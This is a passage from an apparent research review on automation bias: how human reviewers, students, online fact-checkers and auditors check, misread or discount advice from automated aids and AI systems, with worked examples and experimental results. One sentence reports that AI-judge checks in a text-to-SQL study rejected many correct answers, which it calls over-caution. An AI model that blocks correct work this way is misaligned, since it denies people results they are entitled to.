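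Time on a task is easy to record but harder to interpret, because it includes interruptions such as phone calls. *Attention and Social Learning* (2026) treated spending ten seconds or more on a puzzle grid as a sign of attention, since participants could have moved on immediately. Participants then saw another person's answer. Among those who switched to it, 53% had spent at least ten seconds on the grid in the first five rounds, and 36% in the last five. Evidently, someone can check the problem themselves and still defer to another person's answer.

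*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a paper on software that advises doctors on prescriptions, cites studies in which people who verified more, for instance by viewing drug references, made fewer commission errors. It also cites "looking-but-not-seeing" errors, in which people followed wrong advice after opening enough information to refute it.

Eye trackers come closer to measuring what a person saw. In the experiment with 31 screeners, Sterchi and colleagues recorded whether each person's gaze landed on the prohibited item. For familiar items, it did in 71% of images under the normal instruction and 74% under the strict one, a difference that could be due to chance. The stricter instruction therefore seems to have changed how screeners judged what they saw rather than how well they searched. However, 71% is lower than the 79% hit rate, so screeners must have flagged some bags without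 a recorded look at the item. They may have seen it in their peripheral vision or objected to something else in the bag. Missing fixations are good evidence of search failures across many images but weak evidence in any single image.

Gaze data are even weaker evidence of motive. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* explains that researchers often take frequent looks at an automated process as a sign of distrust, though a look indicates distrust only if trust is at issue at that moment. Infrequent looking does not by itself amount to carelessness, and the standard for how much monitoring is enough has to come from outside the log. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions of complacency require that people monitor less than some standard demands and that failures result.

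### The best decision on the same evidence

One such standard is the ideal reviewer in Amin and colleagues' model, who makes the best possible use of the same evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides the gap between the actual reviewer and this ideal into two parts. The method requires people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's, because the interesting cases are those where the two differ.

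In an invented set of 100 invoices, a reviewer and a tool disagree about the amount on every invoice, and exactly one of them is right each time. Half of the scans are clean, and the tool is right on 45 of those 50. The other half are blurred, and the tool is right on only 15. Always siding with the tool gives 60 correct results and always siding with the reviewer gives 40, so the baseline is 60. An ideal decision-maker would side with the tool on clean scans and with the reviewer on blurred ones, and get 45 + 35 = 80 right. This is the benchmark, and the possible gain over the baseline is 20.

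Suppose the reviewer actually sides with the tool 70 times and ends up with 66 correct results. An ideal decision-maker who also had to side with the tool 70 times would choose all 50 clean scans and 20 blurred ones, and would get 72 right. The two losses, as shares of the possible gain, are

reliance loss = (80 − 72) ÷ 20 = 40%

discrimination loss = (72 − 66) ÷ 20 = 30%

The reviewer follows the tool too often and on the wrong occasions. Choosing the wrong occasions can be the worse fault. Someone who sided with the tool the ideal 50 times, but picked those occasions at random, would get only 50 right on average.

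Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations of the advice failed to help because they led people to over-rely on it. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have helped little.

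Neither loss corresponds to misreading or reduced checking. A reviewer who never looks at the scans will agree with the tool in the wrong cases, and so will one who studies them but misjudges which are legible. The method's ideal decision-maker uses all the available information, so comparing reviewers with it cannot distinguish the two errors.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) points out that the ideal result is an upper limit for anyone restricted to the same information. A researcher with a log of the sources that the reviewer opened can therefore recalculate the limit for those sources alone. Suppose the reviewer opened 80 of the 100 scans, half of them blurred. The best use of those 80 gives 64 correct results. For the 20 unopened scans, the best policy is to side with the tool, which gives 12 more, so the new limit is 76. Of the 14 correct results that the reviewer lost,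 4 are due to unopened scans and 10 to poor use of the opened ones. The benchmark leaves out the reviewer's time, so it can't determine whether 4 more correct results would have justified opening the other 20 scans.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) also starts from the evidence, and estimates how much each available piece of information could still add to decisions that people have already made. If a tenant's notice could have greatly improved a set of property valuations, the auditors' decisions did not reflect it, whether the auditors never opened it or did not see what it meant.

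These calculations depend on having many similar cases. When every case is unique, as long audit files tend to be, each one looks perfectly decidable in hindsight, and the benchmark comes out too high. Guo and colleagues treat that figure as an upper bound on the true benchmark and group similar cases to get a lower bound.

### Changing the stakes

Economists can learn something about attention from decisions alone if they control the reward for a right answer. Dean and Neligh (2017), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed students screens of 100 red and blue balls, of which either 49 or 51 were red, and asked which number it was. There was no time limit, so the students could have counted the balls. Each of 52 students saw 50 screens at each of four reward levels. On the screen drawn for payment, a right answer brought a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of winning $40, depending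 on the level.

They applied two tests. The first, "no improving action switches", checks whether a person's actions fit the information the person acquired. For each action, the researcher looks at how often each state of affairs held when the person chose it, and works out whether a different action would have paid better on those occasions. In the ball task, this requires people to answer "49" more often when there are 49 red balls than when there are 51. The second, "no improving attention cycles", checks whether attention responds sensibly to incentives. People should not be able to earn more in total by swapping the attention they gave to one problem with the attention they gave to another. In the ball task, this means accuracy must not fall as the reward rises.

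Accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. Of the students, 81% showed no significant violation of either test, 17% failed only the second, and 2% failed only the first. Some students were close to guessing at any reward, some were almost always right even for the smallest, and others worked harder as the reward grew.

A researcher could apply the first test to an office reviewer who accepts 1,000 figures, 30 of which later prove wrong. Querying a figure would have taken 10 minutes and exposed any mistake, and each missed mistake loses 600 minutes. Querying the 970 sound figures would have wasted 9,700 minutes, but catching the 30 wrong ones would have saved at least 17,700, after subtracting the time spent querying them. Given what the reviewer knew, accepting was therefore the wrong action. But if the reviewer personally loses only 60 of the 600 minutes, the saving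 falls to 1,500, which is less than the time wasted, and accepting passes the test. A researcher who misjudges how much the reviewer stands to lose will therefore mistake a sensible response to weak incentives for an error of judgement.

Someone can pass the test and still have misread sources. The test infers a person's information from their choices, and someone who opens every source but misunderstands some can make the same pattern of choices as someone who opens fewer and understands them all. The test detects misreading only when it leads to a plainly unprofitable action.

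Rising accuracy is more informative, because it means more effort could have prevented some of the errors at low stakes. Signal detection theory takes the information a person receives as given. Dean and Neligh tested that assumption in another experiment with 28 students. One option paid 50 points for certain, and a second paid slightly more or somewhat less depending on the number of red balls, so there was little reason to count. The researchers then added a third option that paid 100 points or nothing, which gave students a reason to count. When they counted, they often found that the second option was best. When it paid more than the sure option, they chose it 56% of the time, up from 28% before the third option was added. If their information had been fixed, the extra option could only have drawn choices away from the second one.

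People might still have a fixed capacity for attention that they merely redirect. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, devised a test for this called "no improving switches". For any two problems *i* and *j*, it requires that

average payoff in *i* ≥ average payoff in *i* with the attention used in *j* and the best action for each resulting belief

If capacity is fixed, a person could have learned in problem *i* whatever they learned in problem *j*, so they would not have missed a better result there. In the ball task, students earned an average of 3.34 points when the reward for a correct answer was 5 points. They were right more often when the reward was 40 points, and that accuracy would have earned them 3.55 points in the 5-point problem, which contradicts a fixed capacity. This test is stricter than the second of the earlier tests because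 fixed capacity requires accuracy to stay the same in tasks like this one, while the earlier test lets it rise with the reward.

Caplin and colleagues applied the test to data from earlier experiments. Fixed capacity failed for judging the colours of balls, counting dots and recognising shapes. For checking equations the evidence was inconclusive, perhaps because people were right more than 80% of the time even for the smallest reward. When people judged the size of an angle, higher rewards made almost no difference, perhaps because looking harder at an angle doesn't help in the way that recounting dots does.

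The same may be true of review work. Matching a figure to a table resembles counting, so better incentives might reduce errors there, whereas some valuation judgements may be more like the angles. Raising the stakes still does not cleanly separate the two kinds of error, because a reviewer with more to lose may open more sources but may also read the open ones more carefully. If accuracy does not improve, the reward may have been too small.

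### Planting errors

Most of these methods work only if someone knows which items were wrong, but in ordinary work nobody has a list of the mistakes reviewers missed. Researchers and employers can get around this by planting errors and using the share that reviewers miss to estimate the share of real errors they miss. This assumes that reviewers treat planted and real errors alike.

Planted errors may change how reviewers behave if they are much more common than real ones. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, had students search for simulated tumours that were present in 4% of images. In one condition, they added enough images with planted tumours to raise the overall share to 44%, and told the participants about it. In the more realistic of their two experiments, both hits and false alarms on the ordinary images were higher in this condition, with false alarms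 almost tripling. *d′* was about the same, which means participants had become readier to report a tumour but no better at recognising one. The comparison was imperfect because two people read each image in the other condition.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, isolated the effect more neatly on a platform where people label images of blood cells. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the images that needed labels. People also labelled images with known answers, mixed in with the others, and received feedback on them. Cancerous cells made up either 20% or 50% of these extra images. With 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the real work, and the balance of their errors shifted towards false alarms. Error rates measured this way are therefore a poor guide to how people perform without the extra images,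 though adding them may be a good way to run a labelling service. Epping and colleagues also re-examined older data, in which people missed 51% of cancerous cells when only one image in ten contained one.

If staff perform like reviewer A while planted errors are common and like reviewer B once the test is over, the office will report that they miss 20% of defects when they normally miss 40%. Planting fewer errors reduces this distortion but makes the estimate less precise. Fifty planted errors among 5,000 items would barely change how common errors are, but if reviewers missed ten of them, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%.

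*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests AI systems that review scientific papers. It spreads 12 planted errors across three copies of each paper and uses a fourth copy, with no planted errors, to measure false alarms. A stated limitation is that the planted errors may not match the mix that occurs naturally.

Results on planted errors can differ greatly from results on real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automated checks on answers that an AI system had drawn from databases. Checks that relied on an AI judge held back 70–90% of planted errors, depending on the kind of error, and simpler rule-based checks held back all of theirs. Yet the overall score held back only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the system had produced by itself. The checks had also held back more than a third of the same answers before anyone planted errors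 in them, so part of their apparent success was over-caution. Human reviewers might show a smaller gap between planted and real errors, which could be tested by comparing how often they catch each kind and how often they reject the same items with and without a planted error.

Reviewers may also recognise that a test item was planted. In Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger's *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners at one airport judged 34% of the threat images that software had projected into real bags to be badly placed or unrealistic.

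When a planted error gets past a reviewer, that alone does not show which kind of error the reviewer made. The type of error planted can help distinguish them, as the contrast between wrong digits and broken rules did in the emissions experiment. A researcher who also has a log of which sources the reviewer opened can fill in the whole table of 100 wrong suggestions.

### What each method can identify

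Even that table does not show why the reviewers left 28 sources unopened. They may have overrated the tool, decided that the check was not worth their time, missed a deadline or met a broken link. To tell these reasons apart, a researcher has to ask reviewers beforehand how often they expect the tool to be wrong, or vary the stakes, the deadline and what reviewers know about the tool's record, one at a time.

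| Method | What it can identify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hits and false alarms (*d′*, *dₐ*, *c*) | How well reviewers tell sound from defective items, and how readily they object | Which error caused a change, since either can alter all three measures |
| Logs of opened sources and time | Reduced checking if the source stayed closed; misreading if the reviewer opened sufficient evidence | Whether the reviewer read the open page, and why another source stayed closed |
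| Eye movements | Search failures, across many items | What the reviewer made of the things they looked at |
| Best decision on all available evidence | The total loss from poor use of the tool and the evidence | Which error caused the loss |
| Best decision on the opened evidence only | Misreading, separately from the loss due to unopened sources | Whether the unopened sources were worth the time |
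| Test of whether actions fit the information acquired | Actions that were unprofitable given what the reviewer had learned | Misreading that looks like a lack of information |
| Higher stakes | Errors that more effort would have prevented | Whether the effort went into opening sources or reading them |
| Planted errors | The miss rate for errors of the planted kind | Which error occurred, unless a log or the choice of plant shows it |

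## Laboratory experiments that record what people check

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology, describe two experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. They planted an error, logged what participants opened, and then asked them what they had seen. The task was supervisory control, in which a person watches a system that runs by itself and steps in when something fails, as a control-room operator does.

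### A life-support system with a diagnostic aid

Participants looked after a simulated space capsule, where software kept the oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within safe ranges. Now and then a valve leaked or jammed, or a sensor failed, and a red light came on. The participant had to work out which of nine possible faults had occurred and send the right repair order. After a wrong order, the light stayed red and the participant had to keep controlling the faulty part by hand. At the same time, participants had two side tasks: noting the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon whenever it appeared.

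A diagnostic aid displayed a diagnosis as soon as the light came on. To verify it, participants had to click on a tank, a flow meter or a graph, which then showed its reading for ten seconds. The simplest faults took two readings to verify, harder ones took three or four, and the hardest took two readings and two adjustments to the system. The researchers had worked out in advance which steps each fault required, so the log of mouse clicks showed whether a participant had checked enough to detect a wrong diagnosis.

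The first experiment had 56 engineering students, who first trained for a whole session and passed a test. Fourteen of them worked without the aid. The other 42 each used one of three versions of it. The first version only diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the steps to take, and the third carried out those steps itself once the participant confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers told these 42 that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check every diagnosis. The aid then diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly and the nineteenth incorrectly.

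Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 without it, 13 identified the same fault correctly. The version of the aid made no significant difference. The aid helped on the other faults, which students diagnosed correctly nearly 100% of the time with it and 91% of the time without it.

Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed for the check. While the aid was still reliable, the students completed 93.5% of the necessary checking steps on average. The share fell from 97.6% for the simplest faults to 91.1% for the hardest, so they checked somewhat less when checking took more effort.

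Manzey and colleagues also measured how long students spent on each reading. Those who caught the wrong diagnosis spent much longer per reading than they had on earlier faults. Those who missed it spent no longer than usual, which suggests they noticed nothing odd. Noticing the contradiction probably caused the extra time, so these data do not show that reading more slowly would have helped the others catch the error.

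### Three routes to a commission error

The second experiment, with 88 engineering students, used only the most automated version of the aid. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped. The student then had to report what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had opened and how those readings related to each other. Eleven students had accepted the wrong diagnosis, and the log and the answers together show three ways of getting there:

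| Route | What the log and the answers showed | Students | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete cross-checking | At least one necessary reading unopened | 6 | Reduced-checking |
| Looking without taking it in | All necessary readings opened, but the student could not report correctly what they showed | 4 | Misreading |
| Discounting contradictory information | All necessary readings opened and correctly reported, but the student still followed the aid | 1 | Misreading |

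Three of the four students in the middle row said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only 4 failed to recall all the readings they had checked. The one student who knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway could not give a clear reason.

Looking at a reading without taking it in counts as a misreading error, but its cause may be closer to that of reduced checking. Manzey and colleagues think the students who did this still performed the checks but had stopped paying attention. Even so, a rule requiring reviewers to open every source could have helped only the six students who left readings unopened.

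The middle row depends on memory, which is a weakness. A student might have seen the low flow, accepted the diagnosis for some other reason, and later remembered the flow as normal because that fitted the decision. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found something similar among professional "glass-cockpit" pilots, who fly with computer displays. When describing their decisions, the pilots tended to remember expected cues that had not been there. The first experiment did not ask what participants remembered, so we don't know how many of its 11 misreading errors came from inattention and how many from discounting.

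Research on flight automation first distinguished errors made without checking from errors made despite checking. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which 80 students flew a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the response rate with the aid was far lower than that of students who had only the instruments. Skitka and colleagues, as quoted by Manzey and colleagues, suggested that people make commission errors either because they do not look for other information or because they discount it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey added the third cause and a method of telling all three apart in *Misuse of automation* (2010), which first reported the experiment with 88 students. In their group's earlier experiments, between 20% and 75% of participants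 had followed a wrong diagnosis, and up to half of those had opened all the information they needed.

### What a first failure changes

Half of the 88 students saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session. Only 2 of these 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. In the groups that worked with the aid for longest, students who had seen the early mistake opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. The students who had seen the mistake slowly regained trust in the aid as it kept diagnosing faults correctly, but they continued to check as thoroughly as before. Asking staff how much they trust a tool could therefore be a poor way to find out how much they check it.

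What people learn from experiencing one type of failure may not extend to other types. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people work on a similar simulation. During training, some of them experienced faults for which the aid raised no alarm. This group later made fewer omission errors than people who had only heard that failures were possible, but was just as likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

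### Fact-checking with an AI's estimate

The capsule experiments show how people end up following a wrong suggestion, but each student faced only one or two. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky collected many more decisions for *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026). Participants recruited through the online platform Prolific judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and about 65% were. For each statement, they could see a probability that it was true, derived from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so about 80% of the statements rated at 80% were true. Participants could look things up and had a link to a Google search. They earned 35 cents for each right answer, and their chance of winning another $20 rose with their accuracy.

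In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's estimate. They were right 73.5% of the time. Copying the AI would have made them right 73.3% of the time, but people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI's estimate was 50%, and so no help, people were right 62% of the time. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy the AI.

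The researchers used these results to design ways of dividing the work. In the second stage, 2,000 new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies:

| Policy | Who decided | What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure with automation | The AI if its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, otherwise people | The AI's estimate | 74.9% |
| No disclosure with automation | The AI if its estimate was at most 39% or at least 68%, otherwise people | Only that 57% of the statements left to people were true | 74.7% |
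| Stoplight | People | One of three values: 24%, 57% or 81% | 72.5% |
| Full disclosure, no automation | People | The AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| No disclosure, no automation | People | Only that 65% of all statements were true | 68.9% |

The first two policies did equally well, within the margin of error. The stoplight and full disclosure without automation also matched each other within that margin. Seeing the AI's estimate made people about 3.5 points more accurate, but people who saw it and made every decision themselves were slightly less accurate than the AI alone. The best policies left people only the statements the AI was unsure about, and seeing its estimate made little difference on those. The first-stage results had predicted the accuracy of all five policies to within 1.6 points.

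### Why people made too little use of the AI

Some of the errors were due to poor use of information that participants already had. Agarwal and colleagues worked out how accurate someone could be with just two numbers for each statement, the AI's estimate and the participant's own final estimate. The best possible combination was right 75.32% of the time, and participants 73.26%. The share of wrong classifications that it would have avoided is

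(75.32 − 73.26) ÷ (100 − 73.26) = 7.7%

This is a minimum, because participants may have known more than their final estimate shows. They could have avoided these errors without further research, so the errors count as misreading rather than reduced checking. The remaining errors could be of either kind, or cases where even a careful person would have been misled.

Participants underused the AI mostly because they overrated their own evidence, and less because they distrusted the AI. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they called certainly true, 16% were false. The researchers also estimated how much weight participants gave each source. A weight of 1 is about right when the two sources are independent, as these nearly were. Participants gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the AI's a weight of 0.8.

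In Bayes' rule, these weights are exponents on the factors by which evidence changes the odds. Suppose a statement starts at even odds, the AI's evidence multiplies the odds that it is true by 5, and the participant's own search divides them by 3. The odds should then be 5 to 3 in favour of true, a probability of 62.5%. A person with the estimated weights treats the AI's factor of 5 as 3.6 (5 to the power of 0.8) and their own factor of 3 as 5.8 (3 to the power of 1.6). They put the probability at 38% and call the statement false.

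Correcting only the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting only the neglect of the AI would have raised it by 0.1. Ideal use of both sources would have raised it by 2.2 points. Telling these participants how good the AI was would therefore have improved their accuracy only slightly.

### Why checking less did little harm

Participants also put in less effort when the AI's rating was more certain. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on a statement the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%. In the second stage, people who saw the AI's estimate and decided every case themselves took 44.6 seconds per statement and reported using outside sources for 63% of statements, compared with 48.3 seconds and 69% without the estimate.

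To measure the harm from this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often participants would have been right on their own evidence alone. Showing the AI's estimate lowered that figure by only 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. On statements that the AI rated above 75%, the figure fell by just 0.3 points, although people spent 7 seconds less. The drop was larger, 2.7 points, on statements rated below 25%, but there were few of those.

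The loss was so small partly because people who saw the estimate still did most of the research that others did, and partly because they cut back mainly where the AI was confident. Its estimates were calibrated, so it was usually right in those cases. With a tool that is confidently wrong, people would put less effort into the items that most need checking. The estimate of lost accuracy depends on three rough measures of effort: time, clicks on the search link and people's own reports of using other sources. None of these shows whether someone read a page attentively, and inattention was the problem for some of the students in the capsule.

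Overconfidence does more harm as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculations with estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which could search the web. Alone, it classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly. If people responded to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's and made every decision themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division of labour would leave people 13.9% of the statements and reach 86.7%. The results for people and AI together are predictions from the 2024 participants' behaviour, as nobody did the task with the newer model's help.

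### Varying overconfidence and effort separately

Overconfidence and effort both varied naturally in the fact-checking experiment, so the researchers had to separate them statistically. Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2026), in *Overprecision and (Ir)rational Inattention*, deliberately changed each one in an experiment without AI. They asked 1,200 adults in Germany to guess the average age of the people in group photographs, such as one of a 1927 physics conference, and to say how far off they expected to be. After five photographs, two thirds of participants learned whether their guesses had mostly been closer to the truth or further from it than they expected.

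Participants then saw five new photographs. This time, after guessing, they saw the true ages of fifteen people in the picture and could revise their answer. For half of the participants, 85 irrelevant words such as "spaghetti" surrounded the ages, so the same information took more effort to find.

People without feedback who saw only the ages moved about 60% of the way from their first guess to the average of those ages, for example from 50 to 56 if the average was 60. Feedback that they had been overconfident raised this to 66%, and the irrelevant words lowered it to 46%. Each had a separate effect, and in this task the irrelevant words had the larger one. They also made the typical participant look more than a second longer and answer less accurately. Long viewing times can therefore mean that information is hard to use, rather than that people are checking it well.

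Bosch-Rosa and colleagues expected clutter to harm overconfident people most. Their planned analysis found no such effect, but a later exploratory analysis found one. They suspect that the feedback hid the effect by also making the task seem harder, and participants who heard that they had been overconfident did rate it as more difficult.

The expectation comes from a model of how much weight a person gives to new evidence:

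weight = *v*/(*v* + *n*) − λ/(2φ*v*)

Here *v* is how uncertain the person believes their first guess to be (its variance), *n* is the noise in the new evidence, λ is the effort that attention takes, and φ is how much being right matters to the person. If the formula gives a negative number, the weight is zero. Overconfident people have a *v* that is too low, which reduces the first term and enlarges the second. They give too little weight to evidence they have seen and see less reason to study it.

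Higher stakes shrink only the second term. Suppose the true *v* and *n* are both 4, so the ideal weight is 0.5, and λ and φ are both 2. A person who knows their own uncertainty gives the evidence a weight of 0.38, and an overconfident person who believes *v* is 2 gives it 0.08. If being right matters ten times as much, the weights rise to 0.49 and 0.31. The overconfident person improves a lot, but their weight stays below one third however high the stakes. This is the model's prediction, which the experiment did not test because it did not vary the stakes.

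The experiment distinguishes between two causes but not between the two kinds of error. Everyone had the ages on the screen, but a participant who adjusted too little may have either skipped some of them or read them all and still stayed too close to the first guess.

### Students, online workers and professionals

Expertise does not seem to remove these errors. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found automation bias in both novices and experts and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. Manzey and colleagues also cite a parallel to the third route among professionals, a simulator study in which pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode and still got the mode wrong. Auditors and inspectors are therefore likely to show the same general pattern, but there is much less reason to expect the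 same rates.

Professionals may underuse AI for a different reason than amateurs do. In an earlier study of radiologists, Agarwal and other colleagues estimated that the doctors gave their own evidence about the right weight (0.87) but gave the AI's too little (0.26). The corresponding weights for the online fact-checkers were 1.6 and 0.8. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. If so, feedback on their own accuracy might help the amateurs, while the radiologists would need better evidence about the tool.

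The rarity of defects at work is a bigger obstacle to applying the results. The aid in the first capsule experiment was wrong once in 19 diagnoses, and GPT-4o would have misclassified more than a quarter of the statements. A compliance reviewer may see hundreds of correct figures before a wrong one. In the second capsule experiment, students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to accept the wrong one than students who had seen 5. But only 11 students accepted it, too few to rule out a sizeable effect. Manzey and colleagues also acknowledge that the students had only a few hours to form habits that take months or years to form at work.

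Participants also found out about their mistakes much sooner than most professionals do. The fact-checkers saw the right answer after every statement, and in the capsule a red light stayed on after a wrong repair order. Auditors may wait years to find out about a mistake, so they have far less chance to learn how often the tool is wrong or how good their own judgement is.

Real liability should make auditors check more than the participants in these experiments did, provided they expect someone to discover their mistakes. The engineering students received €70 for completing the study, and the fact-checkers risked a few cents on each answer, whereas an auditor can lose a licence. It is less clear that liability would help a reviewer who already opens every source but has stopped taking in what is there.

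## Experiments with professional auditors

Experiments with practising auditors avoid some of the problems of testing students and online workers, but they usually answer a narrower question. Participants typically read a case about a fictional client whose managers have estimated something uncertain, such as losses on loans, and want to keep their figure. The participant's own firm supplies evidence that the figure is too favourable. The participant then proposes how much the client should adjust its accounts. Researchers randomly vary one or two details, such as whether a person or an AI system produced the firm's evidence, and compare the average adjustments.

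The size of the adjustment shows how much weight an auditor gave the firm's evidence:

weight = proposed adjustment ÷ difference between the firm's figure and the managers' figure

If the two figures are $10 million apart and the auditor proposes an adjustment of $6 million, the weight is 60%. An average of 60% across a group could mean that every auditor gave the firm's evidence partial weight, or that six in ten accepted it in full and the rest ignored it.

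This design works well for studying how auditors weigh evidence but poorly for studying how much they check. Participants receive all the evidence with the case, so ignoring some of it saves little effort, and they can't call the client or open another file. Researchers also tend to exclude participants who rush through the case or can't answer questions about it afterwards. That is sensible in a study of how people weigh evidence, but it removes the people most likely to make errors from reduced checking.

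### The same evidence from a person or an AI system

*Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) used this design to test auditors for algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a computer's advice more than identical advice from a person. Psychologists had already found this tendency outside auditing. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, people preferred their own predictions of students' performance to an algorithm's, even after learning that the algorithm was more accurate.

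*Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft of the auditing study, reports an experiment with 170 auditors from the four largest firms, who had four years' experience on average. Their fictional client was a bank that had set money aside for loans that might go bad. The amount depended on the value of the borrowers' properties, and many of the valuations were out of date because prices had risen. To update them, the auditor's firm had used three property price indices, while the bank had used only the two that favoured it most. On the firm's evidence, the bank was overstating its earnings by $28 million.

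Some participants read that the firm's in-house valuation specialists had produced this evidence, and others that an AI system called Amadeus had. The researchers described both as reasonably accurate and as approved sources of audit evidence. They also varied how the bank had updated the property values, but kept the bank's figure the same. In one version, loan officers and credit analysts had used their own judgement. In the other, the bank had applied monthly market data to every property by a fixed procedure.

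| Source of the firm's evidence | Bank used staff judgement | Bank used a fixed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | $22.1 million (79%) | $19.8 million (71%) |
| AI system | $19.9 million (71%) | $11.2 million (40%) |

The percentages are the average adjustments as shares of $28 million. When the bank had used staff judgement, it made no significant difference whether the firm's evidence came from the AI or from specialists. When the bank had used a fixed procedure, auditors given the AI's evidence would have left $16.8 million of the overstatement in the accounts, about twice as much as auditors given the specialists' evidence.

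A steady distrust of AI would not produce this pattern by itself. If auditors averaged the two figures according to how reliable they considered each source, they gave the specialists' evidence 3.8 times as much weight as the bank's (79% to 21%) when the bank relied on staff judgement, and the AI's evidence 2.5 times as much. The AI's evidence therefore had about two thirds of the specialists' influence. Had that ratio been the same when the bank used the fixed procedure, the average adjustment would have been about $17 million instead of $11.2 million.

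Commerford and colleagues used participants' ratings to look for the reason. Auditors rated the bank's evidence more highly when it came from a fixed procedure, whether or not an AI had produced their own firm's evidence. But higher ratings went with clearly smaller adjustments only among auditors who were weighing the bank's evidence against an AI's. Auditors in the AI groups also worried more about the source's expertise and expected more difficulty persuading managers to adjust an estimate based on its evidence. That expectation could lead an auditor to propose a smaller adjustment despite believing the AI, but the pattern remained when the researchers controlled statistically for each of these concerns.

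The firm's evidence probably deserved more weight than either group gave it. In the fixed-procedure version, the firm used both of the bank's indices plus a third, so its figure already reflected the bank's market data. Averaging the two figures counts the shared indices twice, an error called correlation neglect. Unless the bank had a good reason for leaving out the third index, the auditors should have moved most of the way to the firm's figure.

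The statistical support is weaker than the table suggests. If the effect of the bank's method did not depend on the source of the evidence, chance would still produce a pattern this strong in the predicted direction 2% of the time. That figure excludes 29 auditors who misremembered the source of the evidence or the bank's method, and including them raises it to 16%. The exclusions were also uneven, removing 12 of 47 auditors from the group with the AI and the fixed procedure but only 3 of 50 from the group with specialists and staff judgement. Only 4% of participants had worked with AI on an audit, and experience may have changed auditors' reactions since.

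### Auditors who feel their skills are out of date

In a survey by the audit software company Caseware, 88% of auditors said that AI tools risked undermining professional judgement. Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues argue in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (2026) that some of this resistance is self-protection. Audit firms now praise data and AI skills, which many experienced auditors consider their weakest. Discounting advice that relies on AI may help them cope with feeling that their expertise is becoming obsolete.

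The researchers tested this in two experiments with experienced auditors. Before working through an audit case, participants wrote about either their strongest professional skills, typically analytical thinking and problem solving, or their weakest, typically data analytics and IT. In the case, they assessed the discount rate that a client's managers had used to value an asset. A discount rate converts future income into a present value, and a lower rate gives a higher value. The managers' rate was aggressive, and a valuation specialist told the auditors so. The specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same in every version of the case, but the specialist relied heavily on AI in some versions and much less in others.

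Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave less weight to the advice when it relied heavily on AI. They also rated the specialist less competent and the advice lower in quality. Those who had written about their strongest skills did not discount it in this way.

The second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about what they had seen on their way to work. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave the AI-based advice more weight than the neutral group did. Moone (2026) reports in *Study* that the researchers suspect many auditors feel inadequate even without prompting, partly because their profession trains them to look for faults.

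These experiments offer better evidence of faulty judgement than the comparison between specialists and Amadeus. An auditor could have sensible reasons to trust a new AI system less than experienced colleagues. But writing about one's own strengths or weaknesses has no bearing on whether a specialist is right, so it should not change how much weight an auditor gives the specialist's advice. Since the advice was sound, the groups that gave it more weight were closer to the right decision.

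Because the specialist was right in every version of the case, it is also unclear whether the writing exercise makes auditors better at judging advice or just more willing to accept it. If the exercise also increased acceptance of wrong advice, a firm that adopted it would replace some under-reliance with over-reliance. Testing this would require a version in which the managers' rate was reasonable and the specialist was wrong.

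### Learning systems and uncertain forecasts

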